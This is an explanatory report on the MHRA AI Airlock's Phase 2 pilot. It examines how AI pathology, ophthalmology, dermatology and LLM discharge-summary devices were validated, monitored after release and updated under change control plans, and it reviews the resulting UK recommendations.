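By the first standard, version 1.1 looks like a routine improvement. The second is harder to apply, because about 27 of every 100 slides would previously have gone to the laboratory but now get an answer from software alone. Many of those slides were too difficult for version 1.0. Panakeia did not separately report the error rate on the newly answered slides, which would be the most useful evidence.

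The company wrote that makers often resubmit their whole file to an Approved Body because the rules are unclear. But PANProfiler is a general in vitro diagnostic, a category that makers certify themselves, so Panakeia would normally make the decision in Great Britain.

### Using tumour content to explain a result

Developers often explain image software with a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the answer. Panakeia argued that two clinicians can interpret the same heatmap differently and that auditors cannot easily test one against a threshold. It proposed two numbers instead. A second AI model sorted the tissue on 545 slides into nine categories, such as tumour, fat, mucus and normal bowel lining, from which the company calculated:

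- Tissue% = tissue ÷ (tissue + background + debris + fat)
- Tumour% = tumour ÷ (tumour + lymphocytes + mucus + smooth muscle + normal cells + stroma)

Lymphocytes are immune cells, and stroma is the supporting tissue around a tumour. A pathologist can tell from a low Tumour% that the software had little cancer to examine. Genetics laboratories make similar quality checks, such as counting how many times a machine has read a stretch of DNA.

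Panakeia wrote that differences in tumour content directly explained differences in reliability, but it published no error rates for slides with high and low Tumour%. The measure also describes the quality of the sample rather than the reason for the answer, so the software can still be wrong about a slide full of tumour. Bass and colleagues examined heatmaps and found that false positives centred on poorly differentiated areas, where the cells have lost their normal structure. This pattern is common in tumours with the deficiency but also occurs without it. Tumour% would not have revealed that mistake, which supports the workshop's preference for using numbers and visual explanations together.

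### Octopath and the "hierarchy of truth"

Octopath counts features such as *mitoses*, or dividing cells. Many mitoses suggest an aggressive tumour, and pathologists use the count to grade some cancers. They often disagree about whether a particular cell is dividing, because dying or damaged cells can look similar. Octopath outlines the cells with Segment Anything, a general-purpose image model, then classifies them with a second model. So far it is for research use only.

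UCL wrote that Octopath was described at the workshop as detecting 32 per cent more mitoses than pathologists, with a molecular stain supporting a high proportion of these detections. The stain marks phosphohistone H3 (pHH3), a protein that changes chemically as a cell divides. These claims were part of the workshop's scenarios, and UCL did not say how many slides were examined or what share of the detections the stain confirmed. The claims are plausible. In *Utility of PHH3 in Evaluation of Mitotic Index in Breast Carcinoma*, Mirzaiian, Tabatabaei Ghods and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 8.6 mitoses with pHH3 and 6.4 with ordinary H&E staining in 90 breast cancers, a difference of 34 per cent.

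If pathologists are the standard, finding more mitoses than they do can lower the software's score. Suppose they mark 100 mitoses and the software marks the same 100 plus 32 others. Measured against the pathologists' marks, 24 per cent of the software's detections are false. If all 32 are real, none of its detections are false and the pathologists missed 24 per cent of the 132 mitoses.

UCL proposed a "hierarchy of truth", in which molecular evidence or patient outcomes could outweigh pathologists' consensus. Workshop participants thought such evidence might be a stronger reference for grading high-risk cancers. UCL presented the hierarchy as a basis for discussion, and the MHRA has not adopted it.

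The pHH3 stain is not a perfect standard either. In *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology* (2018), three quarters of the candidate cells on pHH3 slides were trivial artefacts. *OMG-Net* (Shen, Simard and colleagues, 2024) found that pHH3 also missed some mitoses. When researchers regraded breast cancers with pHH3 in *The value of phosphohistone H3 as a proliferation marker*, 29 cases moved to a higher mitotic grade and 17 to a lower one. Most of the 17 came from older tissue blocks, in which the protein had probably deteriorated.

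A more accurate count can also produce the wrong grade. One breast cancer system gives a tumour mitotic grade 1 for up to 7 mitoses in a set area, grade 2 for 8 to 14 and grade 3 for 15 or more. If software finds 32 per cent more mitoses, a count of 12 rises to about 16 and the tumour moves from grade 2 to grade 3, although the cancer is the same. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) similarly warns that training software on pHH3 results could raise counts and conflict with current grading schemes.

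Molecular staining is therefore good evidence of whether a particular cell was dividing, provided someone checks for artefacts. It cannot show what a higher count means for the patient, which requires outcome data, such as the two-year survival figures the workshop discussed, and probably new grade boundaries. Outcome data would be a slow way to settle disagreements between software and pathologists because it takes years to collect, and outcomes also depend on treatment.

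### Reusing evidence across cancer types

UCL also wanted to avoid validating Octopath from scratch for every cancer. Dividing cells share many features in breast tissue and skin, and the software's basic design stays the same. UCL suggested reusing the scientific case for counting mitoses and the evidence that Octopath detects them, then adding a smaller "bridge study" for each new cancer. Evidence of clinical performance would remain specific to each disease.

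This would help most with rare cancers. UCL mentioned sarcomas for which only about 50 cases a year are available. Even if software made no mistakes in 50 cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so a bridge study of that size would need supporting evidence from other cancers.

Approved Body representatives said current interpretations of the rules typically require new clinical validation for each tissue type, because the cells and structures around a tumour differ from one tissue to another. Inflamed tissue, for example, contains many immune cells that software might mistake for mitoses. Some participants were uncomfortable with a change of use even within one type of cancer. UCL noted that the participants had little time to consider the question and might change their views after more discussion.

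UCL cited "broadly consistent" F1 scores of about 0.84 for breast cancer, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma as evidence that its design worked across cancers. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. UCL's chapter did not include a separate score for each cancer. Shen and colleagues, also at UCL, had tested the same combination of models on the same three cancers and obtained 0.85 for breast cancer and 0.83 for melanoma, but only 0.64 for neuroendocrine tumours. Octopath may have improved since 2024, but if the 0.84 comes from that study, it is an overall score that does not show the poor result for neuroendocrine tumours.

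More recent evidence also supports the Approved Bodies' position. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition covering 12 tumour types in humans, dogs and cats. The entrants included Zhuoyan Shen and Charles-Antoine Collins-Fekete, two of Octopath's founders according to Pathology in Practice's *New AI foundation model offers faster and more accurate cancer diagnostics*. The best F1 score was 0.740, and performance varied considerably between tumours. The false positive rate more than tripled in areas the organisers had chosen for their many cells resembling mitoses.

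A manufacturer can reasonably reuse its software engineering evidence from one tissue to another. It can also reuse its evidence on why mitoses matter, for cancers where doctors have already established that they do. But it needs to test detection accuracy in each tissue, because a strong result in breast cancer did not predict the result in neuroendocrine tumours.

### Week-to-week variation around 91 per cent

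In another workshop scenario, a model's sensitivity was about 91 per cent but varied noticeably from week to week. The model met a fixed requirement of more than 90 per cent, but participants thought the variation might matter more to patients. The MHRA's programme report attributed the variation to "real-world population shift", whereas UCL called the exercise a simulation. Neither published the weekly figures.

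An average sensitivity of 91 per cent could hide a problem. If sensitivity is 97 per cent one week and 85 per cent the next, perhaps because the hospital is receiving different patients, the share of missed cases has risen from 3 to 15 per cent, but the average still passes.

Chance alone can produce similar swings. If the software's true sensitivity stayed at 91 per cent, a hospital with 30 positive cases a week would usually measure between 80 and 100 per cent, and one with 300 would usually measure between about 88 and 94 per cent. A small hospital should therefore combine several weeks of results before concluding that the software has changed.

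It would also need the correct answers, but a hospital that uses PANProfiler to avoid laboratory tests no longer has a laboratory result for most patients. The hospital can calculate sensitivity only if it keeps testing a sample of them, which reduces the promised savings.

### What a national reference dataset would need

Makers test their products on different slides, so nobody can compare the results fairly. Panakeia proposed a national reference dataset with seven requirements, which it drew from a review of publications by Friends of Cancer Research, a US organisation. Airlock experts did not test or validate the proposal.

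| Requirement | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| A match with the intended purpose | A defined clinical use, a suitable mix of cases and enough of them |
| Reliable answers | A validated laboratory test and a procedure for resolving conflicting results |
| Laboratory variation | Several sites, stains, scanners and resolutions |
| Difficult cases | Borderline tumours, uneven samples and slides with artefacts |
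| Representative patients | Records of age, sex and ethnicity that reflect UK cancer patients |
| A fixed statistical plan | Agreed measures, confidence intervals and results for each site and patient group |
| Governance | A responsible owner, oversight, and rules for access and updates |

Such a dataset would need about 200 patients with the condition to estimate a sensitivity of around 95 per cent to within 3 percentage points. At PANProfiler's prevalence, that means collecting slides from roughly 1,700 patients, and more to get equally precise figures for each scanner or ethnic group. The organisers could reduce the total by deliberately including more positive cases, but they would then need to adjust the predictive values to the normal prevalence.

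The slides would also have to stay separate from those that makers use for development. A company that tests repeatedly on the same slides may tune its product to them, even without training on them. Workshop participants therefore preferred an independent organisation to hold the data. They left open who would own and maintain the data, who could have access, and how patients could opt out.

A fixed set of slides also becomes outdated as laboratories change their stains and scanners. The MHRA cautioned that a national benchmark may not replace checks at each hospital. Those checks would still be needed because the share of definite answers differed between sites, at 88 per cent in Leeds and 71 per cent in Northern Ireland.

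## Monitoring and updating an AI device after release

PANProfiler's accuracy varied between hospitals and versions, so tests before release could not show how well it would work a year later. In Great Britain, makers must check how well their devices work after release. This duty, called *post-market surveillance*, applies to every class of device, including those that makers certify themselves.

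### What makers must monitor and report

The current rules are in *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. They took effect on 16 June 2025, according to BSI's *Great Britain’s Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*, and cover devices put on the market from that date.

The maker must write a surveillance plan for each device, setting out how it will collect incident reports, complaints and users' experiences, and how it will compare the device with similar ones. The plan must also include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing the device's risks, and a statistical method for recognising a significant rise in incidents. The maker chooses the indicators, thresholds and method.

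An *incident* can be a malfunction, a decline in performance, a design or instructions that prevent safe use, or a wrong diagnostic result that informs treatment. It is *serious* if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can therefore be a serious incident even if a nurse notices the omission in time.

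| What the maker must produce | Which devices | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious public health threat | All | 2 days |
| Report of a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health | All | 10 days |
| Report of any other serious incident | All | 15 days |
| Post-market surveillance report | Class I and most in vitro diagnostics | Within 3 years, then at least every 3 years |
| Periodic safety update report | Class IIa | Within 2 years, then at least every 2 years |
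| Periodic safety update report | Class IIb, Class III and in vitro diagnostics on specified lists | Within 1 year, then at least every year |

Makers send periodic safety update reports to their Approved Body. The maker of a Class I device has to hand over its surveillance report only if the regulator asks.

If a fault compromises safety or performance, the maker must also correct it "as soon as possible". When the correction is meant to prevent serious incidents with devices already in use, the maker normally sends the regulator a report and a draft of its notice to users before acting, but it can act first in an emergency.

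The MHRA's Phase 2 programme report says the surveillance rules assume that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, and that an identifiable incident will usually prompt action. An AI device's performance can decline without any such incident. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 discharge summaries a week, and the share that omit an important fact rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing. If staff report one omission in 50, the maker will receive about two reports a month before the decline and three or four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

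The decline counts as an incident, and makers must report significant upward trends in incidents. But these trends include only the errors that somebody noticed. To find the rest, makers have to measure the software's output directly, as FAMOS tried to do for chest X-rays in the pilot. The regulations don't specify what to measure or how often.

### The parts of a predetermined change control plan

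If monitoring shows that a product needs an update, the maker must decide whether the update is a *significant change*, one large enough to require notification or a new assessment. The MHRA called the framework for this decision fragmented and dated. Approved Bodies are still working out how to apply it to AI, so makers often have to ask about each case.

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) would settle some of these cases in advance. The Approved Body would review the plan when it first assessed the device, and the maker could later carry out the changes listed in it without a new assessment. NHS England drew up a PCCP for Safe Summarisation, its prototype for summarising hospital stays.

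| Part of the plan | What it settles | Safe Summarisation's version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | What the maker may alter | Prompts, reference material, LLMs and monitoring settings |
| Triggers | What can start a change | For example, a technical fault, user feedback, reduced support from a supplier or a better model |
| Evidence | Which tests the maker must run | A comparison with the existing version and a light clinical review |
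| Acceptance thresholds | Which results allow the change | For a new LLM, no measure significantly worse and no added risk |
| Version control | Which version produced which output | A log of model and prompt versions, with changes to only one type of prompt sentence at a time |
| Rollback | How to undo the change | A return to an earlier version or to manual summaries |
| Sign-off | Who decides | A red, amber or green rating and a person's approval |

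The MHRA found that a PCCP works best when the maker uses the same measures for monitoring and for approving changes. For example, if the rate of unsupported statements is important enough to track every week, a new version should have to stay within a set limit for that rate before release. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, also agreed on the need to consider how surveillance fits into PCCPs (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting*, 2026).

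UK law had no provision for PCCPs during Phase 2. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that draft regulations from 2026 would introduce them for software. They would apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees. Safe Summarisation has the most detailed PCCP from the Airlock, but it would not qualify for one under the draft because NHS England intends to self-certify it as a Class I device. NHS England can still use the plan as an internal procedure, but nobody outside the organisation would have to agree to it.

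### Replacing the LLM in Safe Summarisation

Safe Summarisation first uses an LLM to copy relevant quotations from the notes on a patient's stay, then checks them against the original text. The LLM turns the quotations into a summary with four sections: what the patient reported, what staff found, the staff's assessment and the treatment plan. A clinician can accept each section, send it for editing or have a person rewrite it.

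NHS England tested its plan by replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It described the test in its chapter of the MHRA's case study report. The plan allows such a change if the supplier reports a technical problem or reduces support, or if newer technology performs better.

The team first compared the two models on paper across six characteristics, including how they were trained, how they reason and how they handle long documents. It rated each difference as low, as something to monitor, or as key, meaning that it would require revalidation before release. It rated none as key, partly because the models belong to the same family.

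The older model refused sensitive material more often. This difference needed monitoring because the new model might include details of an overdose or self-harm that earlier summaries had left out. NHS England recommended testing both models on notes containing such details and having a clinician review any new type of content. It also recommended setting a fixed amount of reasoning for the new model, so that any later change to this setting would count as a separate update.

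Next, the team ran the new model on two weeks of clinical notes and compared its summaries with the old model's. The notes were synthetic, and the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* states that the project used no patient data. The team had improved the notes after clinicians found earlier versions too wordy, with unrealistic abbreviations and some types of note missing. NHS England wrote that all its evidence came from a simulated environment. That appears to leave TORTUS as the only Phase 2 product with a real-world test, although the MHRA counted three.

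An LLM judge scored the summaries on five measures:

- *groundedness*, the share of sentences that the notes support
- *completeness*, the share of necessary points that the summary covers
- conciseness
- readability
- toxicity, meaning abusive or threatening language

The team compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

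D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or less. If 30 per cent of the old summaries and 50 per cent of the new ones score 0.8 or less on readability, the gap at that score is 20 percentage points. The test shows whether the largest gap is bigger than chance would normally produce.

| NHS England's criterion for the new model | Result |
|---|---|
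| No measure significantly worse | Not met, because readability fell |
| Completeness significantly better | Met |
| Groundedness significantly better | Not met, because it did not change significantly |
| User feedback unchanged or slightly better | Not reported |
| No safety concerns in a light clinical review | Not reported |
| No increase in risk under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices | Not reported |

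Conciseness also improved. But the MHRA described a system in which a change must pass every defined check before it can proceed, and under that rule the plan should have blocked this one. NHS England did not say whether it would have approved the new model. It concluded that automated measures can detect a change but a person has to interpret it.

Here a person might reasonably have overruled the readability score. The new model packed more information into its summaries, and the judge was told to assume a reader without clinical training and to mark down medical jargon, although most of the tool's main users are clinicians. But if a reviewer can overrule a failed check, the plan needs to state who may do so and on what grounds, or the thresholds will not be binding.

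The groundedness criterion had a different flaw. When the team ran one set of notes through the system 500 times, groundedness stayed at 1.0, the maximum. If the old model usually scored 1.0, the plan would block every new model because none could score higher.

The rule against significantly worse scores is much weaker when the test is small. With 100 summaries from each model, the largest gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 95 per cent level, compared with about 2 points with 10,000 from each. A maker could therefore pass more easily by testing fewer summaries. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable decline in advance and test enough summaries to rule out anything worse.

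### Why the LLM judge was not enough

The judge was Claude 3.7, the same model that wrote the original summaries. NHS England had not calibrated it, which would have meant comparing its scores with clinicians' and correcting the differences. The team cited research by Croxford and colleagues in which an LLM judge agreed with human ratings about 82 per cent of the time. This supports using such judges but doesn't show how accurate NHS England's judge was.

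Completeness scores varied widely across the 500 repeated runs, even though the notes stayed the same. The variation could have come from the summaries, the judge or both, and scoring a single summary 500 times would have helped to show which. NHS England concluded that its measure of completeness was probably inadequate. Better completeness was one of the new model's two advantages, so the case for the replacement is weaker than the significance test suggests.

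The team also tested whether monitoring would detect a change in patients. It added a fictional "disease X" to the second half of a four-week set of notes and plotted the scores on a control chart, which shows when a measure moves outside its normal range. The scores did not reveal the new disease.

NHS England offered two explanations. The surrounding text may have given the summarising LLM enough information to write a good summary, in which case there was no decline to detect. Or the summaries may have got worse and the judge failed to detect it because it also lacked information about the disease. A clinician's review of the summaries could have shown which explanation was correct.

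The team then removed the symptoms and other context from the notes on disease X, and completeness fell. When the team gave the LLM information about the disease, performance returned to its earlier level. The test showed that the plan's steps could work in sequence, from a warning to a repair, but it is weak evidence that the system can detect real drift, since NHS England acknowledged that the scores fell because the notes contained less information.

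The judge also gave errors equal weight, but Airlock participants preferred to weight them by severity. NHS England had planned to check severity and bias but checked neither. It also set its baseline by assessing each summary as a whole, although the CREOLA study had found that errors cluster in the assessment and plan sections.

To measure omissions better, clinicians helped write 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether the patient has allergies. An LLM answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how closely the two answers match in meaning. A score above 0.7 indicates a strong match, and a person reviews the summary if the score is below 0.4. If only the notes contain an answer, the score is 0.

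This method makes clinicians' priorities explicit, but a high average can still hide a dangerous omission. A summary that matched perfectly on 48 questions but left out the allergy would average 0.98. The maker therefore needs thresholds for individual questions, with stricter ones for questions that affect safety.

The MHRA concluded that an LLM judge is not enough as the only check and that automated measures cannot replace calibration by clinicians. NHS England thought that monitoring the notes for unexpected content and responding quickly to user feedback would detect drift better. A related project tracked how much clinicians edited each draft, which revealed a model change that had made the output worse. Less editing, like shorter review times, could mean that the drafts are better or that clinicians are checking them less carefully.

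### Eye2Gene: monitoring without a confirmed diagnosis

NHS England could compare a summary with the notes, but there is often nothing to check Eye2Gene's answers against. Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans for inherited retinal diseases, a group of rare conditions. One model predicts whether a patient has such a disease, and was 93 per cent accurate on independent test data. A second estimates which of 63 genes is the likely cause.

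Genetic testing is the standard for checking the second model, but it is inconclusive in over 40 per cent of cases, and in those the maker cannot tell whether the software was right. The cases that testing does resolve may also be the easier ones, so accuracy among them could stay high while the software got worse for the rest.

Eye2Gene proposed a range of acceptable performance for each model. The first had to be between 70 and 98 per cent accurate. The second had to include the correct gene in its top five suggestions in 68 to 98 per cent of cases. The lower limit for the first model was meant to be the minimum clinically acceptable level. The upper limit was a check for overfitting, in which a model fits its development data so closely that its results look better than they are.

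These ranges are too wide to give an early warning. The first model's accuracy could fall from 93 to 70 per cent, with more than four times as many errors, and still be within its range. Accuracy also depends on who is tested. If one patient in ten has an inherited disease, software that classified every patient as healthy would be 90 per cent accurate.

Small numbers of cases make any limit hard to apply. If a clinic has 20 confirmed cases and the software gets 14 right, its measured accuracy is 70 per cent, but the true figure could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. Combining clinics would give a more precise result but could hide a problem with one clinic's scanner.

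The company behind Eye2Gene considered how it would respond to changes in patients, scanners and the staff who take the images. For a new type of scanner, it would first try adapting the images before they reached the model. It thought this was less likely than retraining the model to require a new assessment. Workshop participants found the plan underdeveloped and wanted much more detail on how the company would make these decisions.

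Workshop participants also did not settle how Eye2Gene could add genes. About 300 genes are known to be associated with these diseases, and Eye2Gene can identify 63. One idea was to name them all in the intended purpose but label the product only for the 63, so that each addition could be a planned update. Participants objected to broad claims without enough supporting data and did not agree on whether adding genes would change the intended purpose. A broad purpose also makes a PCCP harder to approve, because the reviewer must consider more possible patients and settings.

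New genes would require new test cases, and participants disagreed about whether changing the benchmark dataset would invalidate the plan. Keeping the old cases as a separate test would at least show whether accuracy for the original genes had declined. Some participants thought retraining always created a new model, while others would treat it as an update if the design stayed the same and performance did not decline.

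### DeepX AI: good averages and scarce data on darker skin

DeepX AI analyses close-up images of skin lesions that might be cancerous. Specialists see the likelihood of different diagnoses, while non-specialists such as GPs get a recommendation on whether to refer the patient. The version discussed at the workshop was for use in pharmacies.

UK image collections contain few examples of darker skin, so the software may perform worse on it without much effect on average performance. If the software finds 95 per cent of cancers in a group that accounts for 95 per cent of all cases, but only 70 per cent in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still almost 94 per cent.

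DeepX proposed monitoring performance for each group separately. If it fell below a set limit for any group, the PCCP would allow the company to retrain the model with specified types of data and release it after specified tests. Those tests would have to cover every group, because retraining can improve results for one group and worsen them for another.

Finding enough data is difficult. Participants at an MHRA workshop heard that reliable performance across groups might require about ten times as much data as the UK has. The workshop report describes three options for addressing this.

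| Option | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use images from other countries | Real patients, and more of them | They may not represent UK patients or equipment |
| Use synthetic images | Examples of rare cases | They can amplify existing bias |
| Restrict the intended population | Claims match the evidence | Some patients cannot use the product |

Participants were more comfortable with synthetic images for testing than for training. They supported, in principle, planned retraining to close a gap between groups, provided the intended purpose stayed the same. But they did not settle whether a surveillance result could formally trigger such an update, how representative the original data had to be, or which outside data the MHRA would accept.

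Even after retraining for darker skin, the software could perform worse in pharmacies for all skin tones. Development images often come from patients whom a clinician has already selected for further examination, and people who walk into a pharmacy may have a different mix of lesions.

In its programme report, the MHRA recommended that makers monitor subgroups where differences matter clinically and document which groups their data underrepresent. Monitoring is worthwhile even when a subgroup has too few cases to set a firm threshold, because the maker can review each missed cancer individually while it collects enough cases to calculate a reliable rate.

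### Why the type of change does not decide its significance

DeepX also asked whether a PCCP could allow it to phase out clinicians' confirmation of the AI's results. The company regarded this as a small change to the workflow because the model and the stated intended purpose would stay the same.

Removing the clinician's review could greatly affect patients. If the AI misses 5 cancers in 100 and the clinician catches 3 of them, 2 go undetected. Without the clinician, all 5 go undetected, even though the model's code is unchanged. The AI's answer also has more influence on the diagnosis, which may put the product in a higher risk class.

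Workshop participants agreed that a PCCP should not cover changes that raise a device's risk class, and thought that reducing human oversight was likely to be a significant change. They did not decide whether a plan could include a reduction that left the class unchanged. Before clinicians' confirmation is removed, it would be sensible at least to measure how many errors they catch. If they catch very few, the confirmation step may be adding little protection.

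Changes to an LLM product are just as hard to sort by type. Participants thought that adjusting a prompt was usually lower risk, but that switching to another version of the underlying LLM would fall outside a PCCP in most cases. NHS England had included both kinds of change in its PCCP.

NHS England's tests support judging each change by its effects. A few sentences in the prompt telling the LLM to write as a senior consultant significantly improved completeness, and a few telling it to write as an administrative assistant improved readability. A prompt change that turns "likely" into "confirmed" in clinical text could do more harm than a new model that produces much the same summary. The participants' caution about new models is still reasonable, because replacing a model can alter many behaviours at once, including some the maker has not thought to test.

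At the workshop, the MHRA tested a draft flowchart that starts with the intended purpose, moves on to changes in the product and ends with their impact. Participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children was likely to be significant. They did not settle when several small changes become significant together. If a maker allows sensitivity to fall by up to one percentage point per update, ten updates that each lower it by half a point could take it from 95 to 90 per cent and double the number of missed cases. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the total decline.

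A statistically detectable shift may also make no difference to patients. A new retinal scanner can produce images that differ clearly from the old ones, yet the software may be just as accurate. Updating the model in response would add risk for no benefit. Ignoring a harmful change because it isn't statistically significant is more dangerous. In a small group, a few additional missed cancers may not reach statistical significance, but they still matter to those patients.

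The MHRA therefore recommended that makers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds. For discharge summaries, that could mean setting a stricter limit on omitted allergies and wrong drug doses than on awkward phrasing.

### Faster repairs and changes that escape review

The MHRA's main argument for PCCPs is that AI can become less safe if its maker cannot update it efficiently. Without clear rules, makers may also submit minor improvements for full review, a concern that Panakeia raised about PANProfiler. Conversely, a maker may treat an important change as routine, so that no outsider examines it.

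The argument for speed is weaker for urgent faults, because the 2024 regulations already require makers to correct them as soon as possible. The Approved Body then considers whether the correction affects the certificate it issued. Participants in Eye2Gene's workshop session thought a PCCP could cover returning to an earlier version after a disappointing update, but that an acute safety problem should go through the existing corrective action process.

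Rollback also limits the damage from a bad update, but only if the earlier version still works. A supplier may have withdrawn the old LLM, and participants said a hospital may no longer have the staff or procedures to return to manual work. NHS England planned for a local suspension if the necessary change affected some users and a national one if it affected the whole system.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would help most with gradual decline in a device's performance, new equipment and known performance gaps between patient groups, where months of delay can do harm but no single event justifies emergency action. None of the three projects measured how much time a PCCP would save. The clearest candidates are changes with a narrow scope, a tested way to reverse them and a reliable measure of their effect. Adapting images from a new scanner could qualify, but switching to a new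 LLM that only an uncalibrated judge has approved should not.

Clinicians also need to know what has changed. Participants opposed silent updates, even within an approved plan, but worried that users would ignore constant notifications. They preferred a log that users could consult at any time, with alerts only for clinically relevant changes.

Some participants wanted to exclude any change that the maker could not monitor adequately. This is a good safeguard, but it would be hardest on products like Eye2Gene and DeepX AI. Evidence is scarce for some of their patients, and those patients may most need an improved model.

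## Turning the findings into guidance and law

The Airlock's reports are not formal guidance and have no legal force. The MHRA offered the 31 recommendations in its Phase 2 programme report "for consideration" by the organisations concerned, including itself. A manufacturer that ignores one breaks no rule unless the law already requires the same thing. A finding gains formal status only if the MHRA writes it into guidance, or if ministers put it into regulations and get them through Parliament.

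### Who the 31 recommendations are for

The MHRA addressed more of the recommendations to itself than to anyone else.

| Addressed to | Number | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | 13 | Write guidance on PCCPs, significant changes, intended purpose, accuracy measures and human oversight, and improve incident reporting for AI |
| Manufacturers | 10 | Test in realistic conditions, show what a product does through example outputs, and check that human review still works |
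| Approved Bodies | 5 | Check that test data match the planned use, and agree categories of change with makers early |
| Team AB | 2 | Publish shared guidance and examples of good practice |
| All stakeholders | 1 | Find ways to make someone accountable for health products that are not medical devices |

None of the 31 recommendations has a deadline, and under several the recipient need only "consider" something. The MHRA could quickly carry out some of those addressed to it, such as publishing each device's statement of intended purpose alongside its registration. A hospital could then compare that statement with the company's sales brochure.

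Other proposals would take more work. The MHRA suggested defining the "state of the art" centrally for the main AI technologies. The maker of a note-writing tool could then check whether it is now expected to compare notes against the transcript, as TORTUS does, though the definition would need frequent revision. The agency also wants stronger incident reporting for AI, including through the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices. It acknowledged that it would need enough staff to handle any extra surveillance work.

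Some of the advice to manufacturers, such as giving clinical reasons for surveillance thresholds, builds on existing duties. Other advice goes further. A company that develops a product in stages should periodically review how its features work together, which was the difficulty with Numan's chatbot. If the product is close to counting as a medical device, the company should contact the MHRA before releasing it.

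Approved Bodies would save makers time by agreeing in advance which changes need notification, but an assessor that helps to design a plan may find it harder to reject that plan later. Published examples from Team AB would carry less of this risk, because every maker could use them.

### The four main recommendations

The MHRA singled out four recommendations in its summary, starting with guidance on PCCPs. The guidance would explain which changes a plan may include, what the plan must contain and when a change to an AI device is significant. It would have to settle cases such as whether a plan may include replacing an LLM. NHS England included this in its plan, but workshop participants mostly wanted to exclude it. The MHRA also wants the guidance to address the cumulative effect of small updates.

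Updated guidance on qualification and intended purpose would help companies decide whether their software is a medical device. The MHRA suggested considering how decisive the output is, how clinically specific it is, who uses it, and how likely it is to influence diagnosis or treatment. Most of these factors suggest that the version of Numan's chatbot that explains blood results is a device. Note-writing tools are harder to classify, because any summary can influence treatment. The guidance would need to distinguish recording a clinician's decision from making one.

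For AI diagnostics, the agency recommended worked examples of accuracy measures to show when an additional measure is useful and how to adapt concepts from tests that measure the amount of a substance. PANProfiler would make a good example if the template showed the indeterminate slides and per-patient results alongside the sensitivity.

The fourth recommendation concerns products such as wellbeing chatbots and dictation software, which may affect care without being medical devices. The MHRA has no power over them, so it asked all stakeholders for "ecosystem-wide approaches" to accountability. This recommendation is the least likely of the four to lead to anything, because no single organisation has to act. Hospitals could start by using their contracts to require suppliers to state what a product is for, what its limits are and who is responsible for fixing it.

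### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

Ministers have responded formally to a different body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The MHRA launched it on 26 September 2025 to advise on how the rules should change, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, chaired the commission, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was his deputy.

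More than 12,000 clinicians and patients took part in its consultations, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026). A separate call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. Dissatisfied people are more likely to answer such a call, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion across the NHS.

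The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026, with 44 recommendations. It concluded that regulation should be more proportionate to risk, follow a device throughout its working life and involve the whole health system. The first recommendation concerns how to qualify and classify AI devices, the question that pilot applicants had found hardest.

The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and safety information that the public can look up, according to the official summary, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. It proposed telling patients when AI is used in their care. HTN reported that it recommended giving developers predictable ways to contact regulators early and educational material on the regulatory process.

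The Airlock's influence on the Commission is hard to trace. The MHRA wrote in its Phase 2 report that the Commission "draws on learning from the AI Airlock", and that the Airlock team had shared practical insights with it. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs listed what had influenced them: conversations, public dialogues, surveys, the call for evidence, expert working groups and international meetings. The Airlock is not on that list, though its findings may have reached the Commission through the working groups.

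Both bodies favour monitoring devices throughout their lives, but so do many people who had no contact with the Airlock. The agency's statements support the view that the Airlock contributed to the Commission's recommendations in general, but they do not tie any of the 44 to an Airlock test. The Commission's influence on the Airlock is clearer, because the MHRA based the themes of Phase 3 on the Commission's recommendations.

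### Staged authorisation, or "L-plates"

Staged authorisation, the proposal that attracted most attention, would let the NHS use a promising AI tool earlier, under close supervision, while its maker collected more evidence. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compared it to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain.

For instance, a note-writing tool with a diagnosis panel could start in three hospitals, with a doctor checking every suggestion. If the results were good, the regulator might allow it in more hospitals or require less checking. Unlike the Airlock's tests, this would show how doctors and patients respond to the software.

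The learner stage could become permanent, because a hospital that has reorganised its clinics around a tool will be reluctant to remove it, even if the promised evidence is late or disappointing. A workable scheme would need an end date, a stated standard for passing and someone with the power to withdraw the product. It would also need supervisors who keep checking carefully after they get used to the tool.

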